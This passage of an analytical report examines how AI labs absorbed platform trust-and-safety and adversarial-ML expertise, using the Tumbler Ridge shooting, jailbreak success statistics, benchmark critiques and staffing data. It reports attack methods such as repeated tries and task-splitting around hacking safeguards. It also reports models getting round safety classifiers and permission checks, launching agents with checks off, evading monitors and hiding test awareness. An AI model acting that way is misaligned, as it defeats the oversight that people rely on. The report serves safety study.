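She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems are. In April Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Later that month, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the whole procedure. The company now notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In June 2025 the decision had depended on planning, but a person can pose a risk without having described a plan. OpenAI says it would now report the same account, even though the attack came eight months after the ban, so reviewers must be reading "imminent" more broadly than most people would. They need worked examples to apply the word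 consistently, as Facebook's moderators did with the rulebook Dave Willner wrote, but the public version has none.

The procedure closely matches platform practice up to the ban. Software flags an account, trained staff read the messages in context, the company closes the account, and the user can appeal. The ban's effect is different, because removing a threat from a platform stops it from reaching its audience, whereas closing an OpenAI account takes away a tool. The person may still intend to do harm, and the company can no longer see what they write.

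The harm done by mistakes differs too. Where someone is in imminent physical danger, TSPA's guidance is to remove too much rather than too little. With its 2025 threshold for calling the police, OpenAI instead accepted some missed cases to avoid wrongful reports. A reasonable argument for this is that a platform can restore a post on appeal, but nobody can undo a police raid on a novelist who was only doing research. Planned attacks are also far rarer than psychosis, so false alarms would probably outnumber real cases by even more. The argument is weaker once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and found it alarming.

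That may be what happened here. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company's review team recommended telling the police and that company leaders refused. No court has tested the claim, and O'Leary did not say who made the final decision. If the allegation is true, detection and human review both worked, but the reviewers lacked the authority to act on what they found. Trust and safety staff at platforms had made the same complaint to Shulruff and Menking.

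The conversations could help settle how clear the warning was. OpenAI refused to give them to the province, and in October it challenged the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). In December it lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). A media report described by Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, alleges that ChatGPT also took part in violent fantasies with the shooter in the months before the attack. If so, the failure went beyond the decision about the police, because the model's own replies should have triggered its safeguards.

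### Platform veterans and a crisis contractor

OpenAI hired two more people with long careers at online platforms in 2026, both for its Product Policy team. One of them, Brian Fishman, ran Facebook's policies on terrorism and dangerous organisations and then co-founded Cinder, which makes trust and safety software. At OpenAI he works to prevent people from using AI for violence and political manipulation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*. He said the job would span policy, safety and investigations, which had to work together in the Tumbler Ridge case.

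John Buckley became OpenAI's lead on child safety policy. He had led similar work at Google and overseen enforcement for YouTube Kids in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but joined OpenAI from the toy company LEGO. Buckley said OpenAI's existing child safety work had helped persuade him to join. He mentioned parental controls and Trusted Contact, a feature that lets adults name someone whom OpenAI can notify if they seem to need support. Both were in place before he arrived, so they were not his work. Neither man's appointment has yet led to a publicly visible change, such as a new rule or test.

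OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also buy help from ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company. When a chatbot detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine matches the user with a nearby service run by people. It checks a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). Matching users with nearby services addresses a problem Mu and her colleagues noticed in 2024, when labellers preferred a US hotline for everyone.

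The labs had hired ThroughLine before the shooting. Its founder, former youth worker Elliot Taylor, now wants to extend the service to violent extremism, with guidance from the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online hate that began after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. A specially trained chatbot would talk to the user and refer them to mental health services. Taylor gave no release date and had not decided whether the tool would ever alert the authorities.

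He also objects to platforms cutting off people who break the rules. If an AI shuts down a conversation after someone discloses a crisis, he told Reuters, "that person might still be without support". Reuters also cites New York University research that found militant sympathisers moving to less regulated services such as Telegram when moderation increased. Taylor has an interest in the argument because he sells the alternative, but part of it is supported by Tumbler Ridge, where the ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT or get her any help. But a referral depends on the user's cooperation, and someone determined to attack a school may ignore it.

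### Extremism without a definition

Platforms spent years deciding which groups and statements count as extremist. Heath (August 2026) argued in *Closing the Gap* that AI labs had not done this in their public safety documents. OpenAI lists extremism as a category of forbidden content in its system card for GPT-5.5, the report it published with the model. Anthropic mentions it as a red-teaming scenario for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither company defines the term there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also don't list terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk area in their frameworks for catastrophic harm, although OpenAI names terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

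The missing definition makes published scores hard to interpret. In OpenAI's tests of the October 2025 update, extremism was the only category of forbidden content in which the new model did worse, with acceptable replies falling from 93.3% to 92.5%. The drop is small and may be due to chance. A reader can't tell whether the test covers recruitment, praise for an attacker, or a lonely teenager repeating slogans, which call for very different replies.

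Heath also thinks that platforms' existing tools work poorly for AI models. Companies in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism share digital fingerprints of known propaganda so that members can recognise copies, but a model can produce a new version every time, with no matching fingerprint. He wants labs to share patterns of misuse instead, and to run regular red-teaming exercises with terrorism specialists. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that fear of engineered plagues and nuclear bombs has drawn attention away from more likely forms of terrorism.

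Heath red-teams for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant and runs a company that works on such evaluations, so he could benefit if labs took his advice. He acknowledges that some terrorism scholars consider the threat overstated, because extremists' use of AI has been mostly experimental. His point about definitions holds even if they are right, since a company has to define a problem before it can show that the problem is rare. A definition of extremism would not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, though, because OpenAI had already found that the user had broken its rules on violence and still had to decide whether to call the police.

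## How each group measures a safeguard, and what each measure misses

A trust and safety team and an attack researcher can test the same classifier, calculate correctly, and still disagree about whether it works. Suppose a lab runs a classifier on a million messages, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break the lab's rules. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

### One classifier, two scores

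The classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 violating messages. The share of messages that get through and do harm falls from 0.1% to 0.005%, which a platform would count as a great success. But the classifier also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, so its precision, the share of its 10,940 flags that are right, is only about 9%. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. If every flag blocks an answer, almost 10,000 harmless requests go unanswered.

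An attack researcher thinks about one determined person who can try again after each failure. If every try has the same chance *p* of getting through, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try has about a 64% chance of getting past the classifier within 20 tries and about a 95% chance within 60, so by this measure the classifier only delays a patient attacker.

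The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real ones are not, so it can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A classifier may catch some requests however the attacker words them, so further tries add less than the formula predicts. But attackers also learn from their failures, and a jailbreak that has worked once can often work again. Account bans reduce the overall chance of success by limiting the number of tries. In the table below, the first try always has a 5% chance of success.

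| Assumption | 1 try | 20 tries | 60 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every try has the same chance | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| One request in ten gets through half the time, and the rest never do | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Each failure teaches the attacker enough to add one percentage point | 5% | 96% | Over 99% |
| The lab closes the account after three blocked messages | 5% | 14% | 14% |

In published tests of prompt injection, the success rate rises more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if each attempt were independent. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, an attack got through 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, according to VentureBeat. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th. The formula for independent attempts is more accurate over a few tries. Anthropic's *System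 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5 a rate of 0.4% for one try, 3.6% for ten and 4.8% for fifteen, where the formula predicts 3.9% for ten and 5.8% for fifteen. Fable 5.1 itself scored 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%. These attacks came from a fixed list, so the figures do not measure how often a new attack designed for Fable 5.1 would succeed.

Most safety benchmarks give the attacker only one try or a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the results of many tries from a smaller test. They let the chance of success differ from one request to another and derive an approximation for large *N*:

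$$S(N) \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha}$$

- *S*(*N*) is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once in *N* tries.
- *C* is a constant that the researchers estimate from the smaller test.
- *α* is small when many requests have almost no chance of getting through, and success then grows slowly.

If *α* is 0.4, doubling the number of tries removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate for 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. One attack did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a single-try test can rank attacks in the wrong order.

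The approximation treats repeated tries at the same request as independent, so it still leaves out what an attacker learns from earlier tries. Anthropic has an internal test that includes this learning. An attacking model gets 400 calls to the protected model, sees which ones the safeguards block, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. In this test, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

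Bans help only if getting another account is hard. Someone with 20 accounts and three tries on each is back to 60 tries and a 95% chance. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account shows that a ban does not always keep a person out.

The false-positive rate also limits how readily a lab can ban people. At a rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has about an 8% chance of being falsely flagged at least three times, if the flags fall at random. In practice, they would fall mostly on people such as virologists and security engineers, whose work resembles the forbidden subjects. A lab that wants to ban attackers quickly therefore needs either a much more precise classifier or people to review the flags.

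### Matching the score to the harm

Prevalence is a good measure of harms that are frequent but do limited damage each time, such as spam, insults and petty fraud. The total damage is roughly the number of incidents times the average damage, so halving the incidents halves the harm.

For biological weapons, a worst-case test is more useful than measuring prevalence, because a single success could outweigh everything the filter stopped. Prevalence is also almost impossible to measure when perhaps one user in many millions is trying to build such a weapon.

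The worst case still has to match how the harm would happen. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it expected that someone building such a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Suppose the person needs 30 answers and each try has a 5% chance of success. On average that takes 600 tries, 570 of which the classifier blocks. If the lab closes an account after three blocked messages, the person would need about 190 accounts. A universal jailbreak would remove nearly all of these obstacles, because most questions would get through on the first try and few messages would count towards a ban.

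*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if every repeated attempt at a request succeeds. This stricter definition would badly understate the danger from a thief who needs to get through only once. It better fits a novice who needs dozens of answers and cannot tell which are wrong.

Neither score works well for hacking, because a single success may be trivial or disastrous. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which followed the suspension of Fable 5, is meant to measure that difference. It combines four criteria into levels from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets a 0, whatever its scores on the other criteria.

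Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have received a high rating, but the same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale accounts for how easily people could find a jailbreak but not how many use it, so a lab would still need monitoring to know how much damage was occurring.

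### When the labels are wrong

Someone, or some model, has to decide which texts are harmful before a lab can calculate either score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out how mistakes in those decisions affect prevalence at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform:

$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

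- *θ* is the true prevalence, and *m* is the prevalence that the labels show.
- *r* is the labeller's recall, and *f* is its false-positive rate.

False positives distort prevalence estimates most when a harm is rare, as in OpenAI's estimates of users in distress. The hypothetical classifier, with a false positive rate of 1%, would give a prevalence of 1.09%, about eleven times the true figure.

A team that knows *r* and *f* can solve the equation for *θ*, but the answer is very sensitive to small errors. If the team believes *f* is 0.9% when it is 1%, it will calculate a prevalence of about 0.21%, twice the true value.

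Pinterest measures prevalence more efficiently by sampling risky-looking content more often and then giving each of those items less weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. A language model labels the sample, and specialists check its work. This cut labelling costs to less than a tenth of what they were and let the company measure prevalence every day. Labs could use the same method for rare harms, but weighting by views would not help them, because an insult and a page of weapon instructions in a one-to-one chat each count as one message.

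The same equation applies to the success rates that attack researchers measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, with the true success rate in place of prevalence. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the automated judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer.

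Chouldechova and her co-authors also found test requests that were not harmful. One widely cited study had 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, including a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. The study had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time despite OpenAI's ban. Platform policy teams routinely write and check such rules, so trust and safety staff could have prevented this error.

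Another study compared 392 responses per request from its new attack with a single response from an older one. It counted the new attack as successful if any of the 392 worked, and concluded that it was much better because it succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for the older one. A request with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on Llama 2, an older Meta model, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. Repeating each plain request 50 times produced at least one success for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

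### Lessons from the platforms

Platforms could often recognise abuse by how it spread. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, gives the example of a misinformation classifier that might barely use a post's content and instead track how quickly, and in what pattern, people reshared it. Private chats lack this signal. Labs can still study account behaviour, as the essay notes, but they depend much more on judging the text itself.

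Repetition helped platforms too. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) describe a day in 2023 when the US clearinghouse for child abuse reports received a million of them because of one viral meme. Staff coped because software could group the copies. AI could produce a million different images, which would be much harder to group.

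The essay also criticises the industry for spending fifteen years asking whether each item should stay up or come down. Precision and recall encourage this habit, because a team can calculate them only if every item has a yes-or-no label. A chatbot has more options, such as asking what the user needs. The essay proposes using the check on a user's message to give the model information about the situation, putting most of the effort into training, and keeping filters on the answers as a last resort.

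This is good advice for a conversation with a distressed user, and OpenAI already partly follows it by training on safe completions. It is less convincing for weapons. Nasr and colleagues beat every training-based defence they tested, so a lab has good reason to back up the training with a filter. The essay's author also has an interest in the argument, as an employee of Forum AI, which mostly evaluates the behaviour that training produces.

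In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws five lessons from her work on platform safety, including her time at TikTok. She wants AI companies to include social as well as technical expertise in their safety teams, design safety in from the start, be open about failures, prepare for unintended harm, and involve the people a product may hurt. She thinks red-teaming relies too heavily on technical experts, who may not speak the relevant languages or may overlook risks that are obvious to vulnerable people.

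One of Vykhrest's examples shows that both scores can miss a flaw in the policy itself, which a person then has to notice. A leaked Meta policy allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A classifier that enforced this policy perfectly would have had perfect precision and recall. A jailbreak test would have found nothing wrong, because a child did not need a jailbreak to have these conversations. However, Vykhrest offers no way to measure whether her five lessons work.

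Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, makes a similar case for platform experience. In a Stanford lecture, *AI Safety Part I* (2026), he says trust and safety has decades of experience with problems that AI safety is "just discovering". He lists deepfake fraud and AI-generated child abuse images as misuse that is already happening. According to his comparison, the only kinds of misuse covered by OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks for severe risks are hacking and weapons. He also cites a Stanford index that found labs least open about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has. A reader can therefore often learn how a model did against attackers before its launch, but rarely how common a given harm became afterwards.

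### Requests no criminal would write

Attack researchers often test models with requests that sound unrealistic. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, overuse openly incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught". A model can do well on these tests by recognising the phrases.

Many of the requests were also nearly the same. At a fairly loose similarity threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with almost 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Refusing dozens of versions of one request shows little more than refusing it once, so the score can exaggerate a model's safety. AdvBench came from the 2023 paper on automated jailbreaks that Kolter and Carlini co-wrote. Thousands of papers have cited these two sets or others derived from them.

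Golchin and Wetter also say that even criminals with little skill rarely write so openly. Investigators' cases make this doubtful, since the user who targeted Sanae Takaichi and the "Date Bait" scammers both told ChatGPT openly what they were trying to do. Perhaps the labs mostly catch careless people. Either way, the labs' trust and safety teams have a sample of real misuse, which would be a better guide to how attackers write than researchers' intuition.

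An attack success rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Over-refusal made Anthropic's first classifier prototype unusable. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless ones too.

Testing models on both malicious and permitted requests shows the trade-off. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of permitted ones, while Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. If a million requests arrived and 1,000 were malicious, Mythos 5.1 would, at these rates, refuse 67 more malicious requests than Opus 5 and fail to help with about 13,000 more permitted ones. The second difference would probably be smaller in practice, because Anthropic chose permitted requests on sensitive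 subjects. Deciding which model has the better balance requires an estimate of how common malicious requests are, which attack research does not provide.

### Harms that neither score captures

Both scores work best when the developer can see its users' messages, which it can't do when people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Stamos points out that the developer of a closed model can add filters and monitoring and fix a weakness for everyone at once, but nobody can fix the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. He counts more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" on Hugging Face. Labs can't sample private conversations with these models to measure prevalence, and they can learn little about an altered copy from an attack test on the original model.

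Anthropic's severity scale accounts for open models indirectly, by comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can already do using other tools. As open models improve, a jailbreak of a closed model will correctly receive a lower rating because it adds less to what attackers can do, even though the world is no safer.

People can also assemble something harmful from requests that are harmless on their own. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and reported 11 possible failures. In ten of them, testers had split a task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of the ten produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only when a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

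A classifier could label every one of those requests correctly and still not prevent the result. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help, but it reports no test of this. If it is right, the testers gained little. Anthropic's summaries of account activity may reveal a pattern across many harmless requests, but not what the same person is asking another company's model.

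Misalignment is even harder to score, because there may be no attacker and no forbidden request. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model, trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and occasionally started other agents with those checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions.

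This figure measures the prevalence of misalignment and, as usual with prevalence figures, counts only what the monitors caught. In ten million completions, a rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 1,000 cases. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model's own written reasoning is part of the evidence about its behaviour, whereas a platform's spammers, who also try to hide, do not usually write the logs that investigators read.

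Tests before release can also mislead because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did so at significant rates and did not always mention it in its reasoning. Good behaviour in such a test may not continue when the model believes it isn't being graded. Anthropic tries to detect this awareness in the model's internal activations and suppress it during some tests, which neither moderators nor jailbreak researchers have had to do with the people they study.

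## The size of the movement and its effect on lab priorities

Nobody has published how many people have moved from trust and safety or attack research into AI labs. The labs do not break down their staff by previous profession, and the known moves mostly involve people senior enough to have a conference biography or a newspaper profile. Rough figures exist for the trust and safety profession and for the labs' safety teams, and the two groups differ enormously in size.

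### Layoffs at the platforms

*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites a TSPA estimate of more than 100,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide. Meta reported 40,000 people working on "safety and security", which is a broader category.

Platforms began cutting these jobs in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. That November, Twitter laid off 15% of its trust and safety department and all but one member of its ethical AI team, according to AlterNet's *Fact-checking on social media becoming a thing of the past*. *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*, from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, says Twitter fired 80% of its trust and safety engineers. Both figures could be right, because engineers were only part of the department.

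Figures for other companies are even harder to use. Meta laid off 11,000 people in late 2022, about 13% of its workforce, and Snap laid off 1,000, Courthouse News reported. The Shorenstein Center counts over 40,000 layoffs at Meta, X and Google, but that total covers every kind of job. Job postings are a better sign of what happened to the profession. Postings for "trust and safety" fell by 70% in a year, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams* (2023).

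The cuts continued for years. TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress in January 2024 that the company would spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety. That October TikTok laid off hundreds of employees, many in Malaysia, and it cut its trust and safety team further in early 2025, according to Allwork.Space's *TikTok slashes trust and safety team* (2025).

In *The end of trust and safety?*, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about these upheavals, who described layoffs, reorganised teams, narrower responsibilities and unstable career paths. The researchers blame political pressure and changes in what executives wanted. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, says they interviewed twenty people and quotes one who thought companies were testing "how little moderation they can do". Moran and colleagues' study helps explain why people might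 want to leave, but it does not trace where they went.

At the profession's 2025 conference, some workers told the newsletter Platformer that their jobs were mostly the same, partly because new laws had forced companies to pay attention to child safety. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* reported that others were quitting or taking medical leave for burnout. Workers who replied to that article described a shrinking field with fewer employers, according to Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*.

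Layoffs could therefore have pushed people towards AI labs, but they do not explain the best-documented moves. Dave Willner left Airbnb in 2021, before the cuts began. Brian Fishman came to OpenAI from a software company he had co-founded, and John Buckley came from LEGO. Layoffs may have mattered more for analysts, engineers and reviewers, but the press does not cover their moves and there is almost no other evidence about them.

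### The size of the labs' safety teams

Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred people. Olson calls the estimate rough, but the known team sizes also suggest a small number. OpenAI had only a handful of full-time threat investigators in October 2024, and Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team had ten members when the company announced it in early 2025.

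If the labs employed 400 safety staff and all of them came from trust and safety, they would still be only 0.4% of the profession, by TSPA's estimate of its size. The labs can therefore have hired only a small share of the people whom platforms laid off. Even so, a few recruits can make a large difference to a small team. Five former platform investigators would make little difference at Meta, but they could have made up most of OpenAI's investigations team in 2024.

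Olson's estimate dates from March 2026, before Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards for Claude Fable 5. It is also unclear whether she counted contractors, such as the workers who labelled text for OpenAI in Kenya. There is no comparable estimate of how many people do adversarial machine learning research, so nobody can say what share of that field the labs have hired.

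Job titles would not be enough to determine the size of the movement, even if the labs published them, because similar work may appear under "integrity", "policy", "safeguards" or "trust and safety". Some people, such as Hadi Salman, also change subject when they change employer.

### Companies that passed over their own trust and safety staff

Some companies assigned the risks of generative AI to a department other than trust and safety. ActiveFence, which sells moderation and AI safety services, describes a customer at a large multinational who had set aside part of her trust and safety budget for these risks. In early 2023 her employer cut her budget and staff and gave the work to a new responsible-AI department. ActiveFence says it has since seen the same thing happen to trust and safety leaders at several major technology companies.

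It blames both sides' lack of knowledge. One trust and safety team bought AI testing services it did not fully understand, then refused to let its suppliers talk to the company's AI safety team for fear of losing the project, which it lost anyway. Responsible-AI staff knew about bias and fairness but often had little experience with suicide or child exploitation. Some of them trained models without a written safety policy, which a platform's policy team would have considered essential.

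ActiveFence does not name the companies, and it has a commercial reason to tell trust and safety managers that they need help. Its account is also incomplete, because responsible-AI teams lost staff too. Twitter nearly eliminated its ethical AI team, and the streaming service Twitch laid off both responsible-AI and trust and safety staff, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs raise new alarms about how platforms protect users* (2023). ActiveFence also mentions one company that put its trust and safety department in charge of red-teaming all its generative AI products.

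These anecdotes come from companies that already had a trust and safety department when they began building generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had to build theirs from scratch, which may have made it easier for platform specialists to influence decisions there than at their old employers. The arrangement did not last at OpenAI, which split up Willner's division within months of his departure.

### Did the hires come before the priorities?

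The labs' emphasis on misuse has three plausible explanations. The recruits may have brought the concern with them. The labs may have hired people to deal with problems that their products or governments had already forced them to address. Or hiring and concern about misuse may have reinforced each other, with early recruits finding problems that gave the labs a reason to hire more people.

The first explanation predicts that a lab started working on a problem after the relevant person arrived. The table compares the dates.

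| Recruit | Already under way | Published or introduced later |
|---|---|---|
| Dave Willner, OpenAI, February 2022 | Labelling of harmful text by Sama, from November 2021 | Moderation classifier, August 2022; GPT-4 as moderator, August 2023 |
| Aleksander Madry, OpenAI, 2023 | Published work on adversarial examples, from at least 2017 | Preparedness team, 2023 |
| Ben Nimmo, OpenAI, February 2024 | Reports on malicious networks, which began at about the same time | Influence reports using his Breakout Scale, from about May 2024 |
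| Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, March 2025 | First Constitutional Classifiers paper, January 2025 | Joint study that broke twelve defences, October 2025 |
| Dave Orr, Anthropic, summer 2025 | ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Second-generation classifiers, early 2026; Fable 5's hacking classifiers, June 2026 |
| John Buckley, OpenAI, 2026 | Parental controls and Trusted Contact | No visible change so far |

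In nearly every case the lab was already working on the problem, which favours the second explanation. Nimmo is the main exception. OpenAI began its reporting at about the time he arrived, and it adopted a scale he had invented. But the company must have decided it needed an investigator before it hired him, so even he influenced how OpenAI did the work more than whether it did it.

Madry's case is harder to classify. He set up a new team on catastrophic risk, a different subject from his academic work on robustness. The dates don't show whether OpenAI recruited him to carry out a plan it already had or he helped persuade the company to make one.

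Dates can mislead in other ways. Willner consulted for OpenAI in 2021, before he became its head of trust and safety, so he could have influenced decisions that seem to predate him. Labs also take months to fill a job, and an earlier recruit may have asked them to create it.

Often a product, a company policy or a government makes a problem urgent for a lab regardless of who is on its staff, which explains the lab's priorities more simply than staff movement does. OpenAI needed a filter for DALL-E because users would try to make obscene pictures with it. Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet its commitments about dangerous capabilities, and it built another classifier after the US government restricted Fable 5. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised Canada direct police contacts and better detection of banned users.

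Meta's record is also evidence against the idea that trust and safety staff determine a company's priorities. It had one of the largest trust and safety workforces in the world, yet a leaked policy allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Jackson adds that Meta and Google kept offering chatbots to teenagers despite growing evidence of harm. Employing child safety specialists did not prevent these decisions at Meta, perhaps because the company did not consult them or overruled them.

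Some evidence supports the third explanation, mostly from investigations. Anthropic's investigators use what they learn from each case to improve the company's classifiers and policies, so finding one kind of abuse can create work for other teams. Nimmo's scale also spread beyond OpenAI, and Anthropic now uses it to rate the operations it finds. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy team and later led research on distressed users, although lawsuits and press coverage were making that subject hard for OpenAI to ignore.

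The second explanation best fits the labs' choice of problems, while the recruits had more influence on how the labs tackled them. This conclusion is based on only a few senior people and on what the labs chose to publish. These dates would not show the influence of a junior employee who persuaded a manager to look into a new kind of fraud.

### Specialists in weapons and explosives

Some of the labs' safeguards work requires knowledge that neither trust and safety nor adversarial machine learning provides. In March 2026 Anthropic was recruiting a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives", and OpenAI had a similar job, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), which cites the BBC. The aim was to stop models from helping people make weapons, including "dirty" bombs that spread radioactive material.

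A platform moderator can recognise praise for a bombing, and an attack researcher can find a prompt that gets past a filter, but neither would necessarily know whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic needs people who can judge this to draw the line between school chemistry and weapons chemistry in its classifiers' constitution, and to decide whether a jailbroken answer is accurate enough to be dangerous.

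The timing again suggests that the priority came first. Anthropic had published classifiers for chemical weapons more than a year earlier and had used them in a product since May 2025. The vacancy shows that by 2026 Anthropic was looking for staff outside both trust and safety and machine learning, though it had probably consulted such specialists before.

### The argument under Dave Orr's recruitment post

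A few weeks after joining Anthropic in 2025, Dave Orr sought recruits on an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (2025), he explained that the company had activated its ASL-3 protections and now had to make them work. He wanted people with a strong background in machine learning, with "No specific safety experience needed." The post is good evidence that the policy came before this round of hiring, and that Anthropic was willing to train people who came from neither of the two older fields.

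The job Orr described still combined methods from both fields. Staff would defend classifiers against jailbreaks and use "account signals", the kind of information about user behaviour that platforms use to find spammers. Orr wrote that he had worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind.

One commenter replied that most people who could do this job could do something more useful. The argument concerned the probability of catastrophe and had four parts:

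- Misuse is less dangerous than misalignment.
- Developers are closer to solving misuse through their own services, or could solve it more cheaply.
- A solution would prevent only a small part of all misuse, because people can also use stolen models or open-weight models, which the commenter put 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.
- Most of the misuse risk from developers' own services comes from companies other than Anthropic, and better safeguards at Anthropic probably wouldn't help them. Work on misalignment might improve safety at several companies.

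Orr agreed that alignment was "super important". On the point about other companies, he replied that Anthropic could set an example for its competitors, and that its work had "meaningfully influenced" him when he was at Google DeepMind. Someone else asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research, which would help other labs copy it. The answer was "We certainly plan to!"

Anthropic has largely kept that promise, most clearly with its 2026 paper on the second-generation classifiers, although it still keeps some details secret. Orr's experience is first-hand evidence that one lab's work can influence people at another, though he did not say what he did differently as a result.

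Another commenter thought the best reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and the political and policy work, might also help against misalignment. They thought a Safeguards job could contribute about as much to that goal as reasonably thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially for someone who tried to make it relevant. But they advised people mainly worried about misalignment to choose the alignment team unless they were unusually well suited to safeguards.

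A system that watches for dangerous answers could also watch for a model getting around its own restrictions. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team was meant to study both problems from the start, and the company has since used monitoring to find cases where Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks. It is unknown whether the people who built the weapons classifiers improved this monitoring.

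Nobody in the exchange answered the point about open-weight and stolen models. ASL-3's protection against theft partly addresses it, but Anthropic's filters have no effect on other developers' open models. If open models are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, blocking a new dangerous ability on closed services still delays public access to it by about that long, provided other companies block it too. Governments and software companies could use the delay to prepare.

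The claim that misuse was close to being solved has held up less well. Anthropic did make its filters far cheaper, but government testers kept finding universal jailbreaks, and a narrower jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. The commenter had also left fraud and users in distress out of the comparison. These problems rarely threaten civilisation, but dealing with them is a large part of former platform staff's work at the labs.

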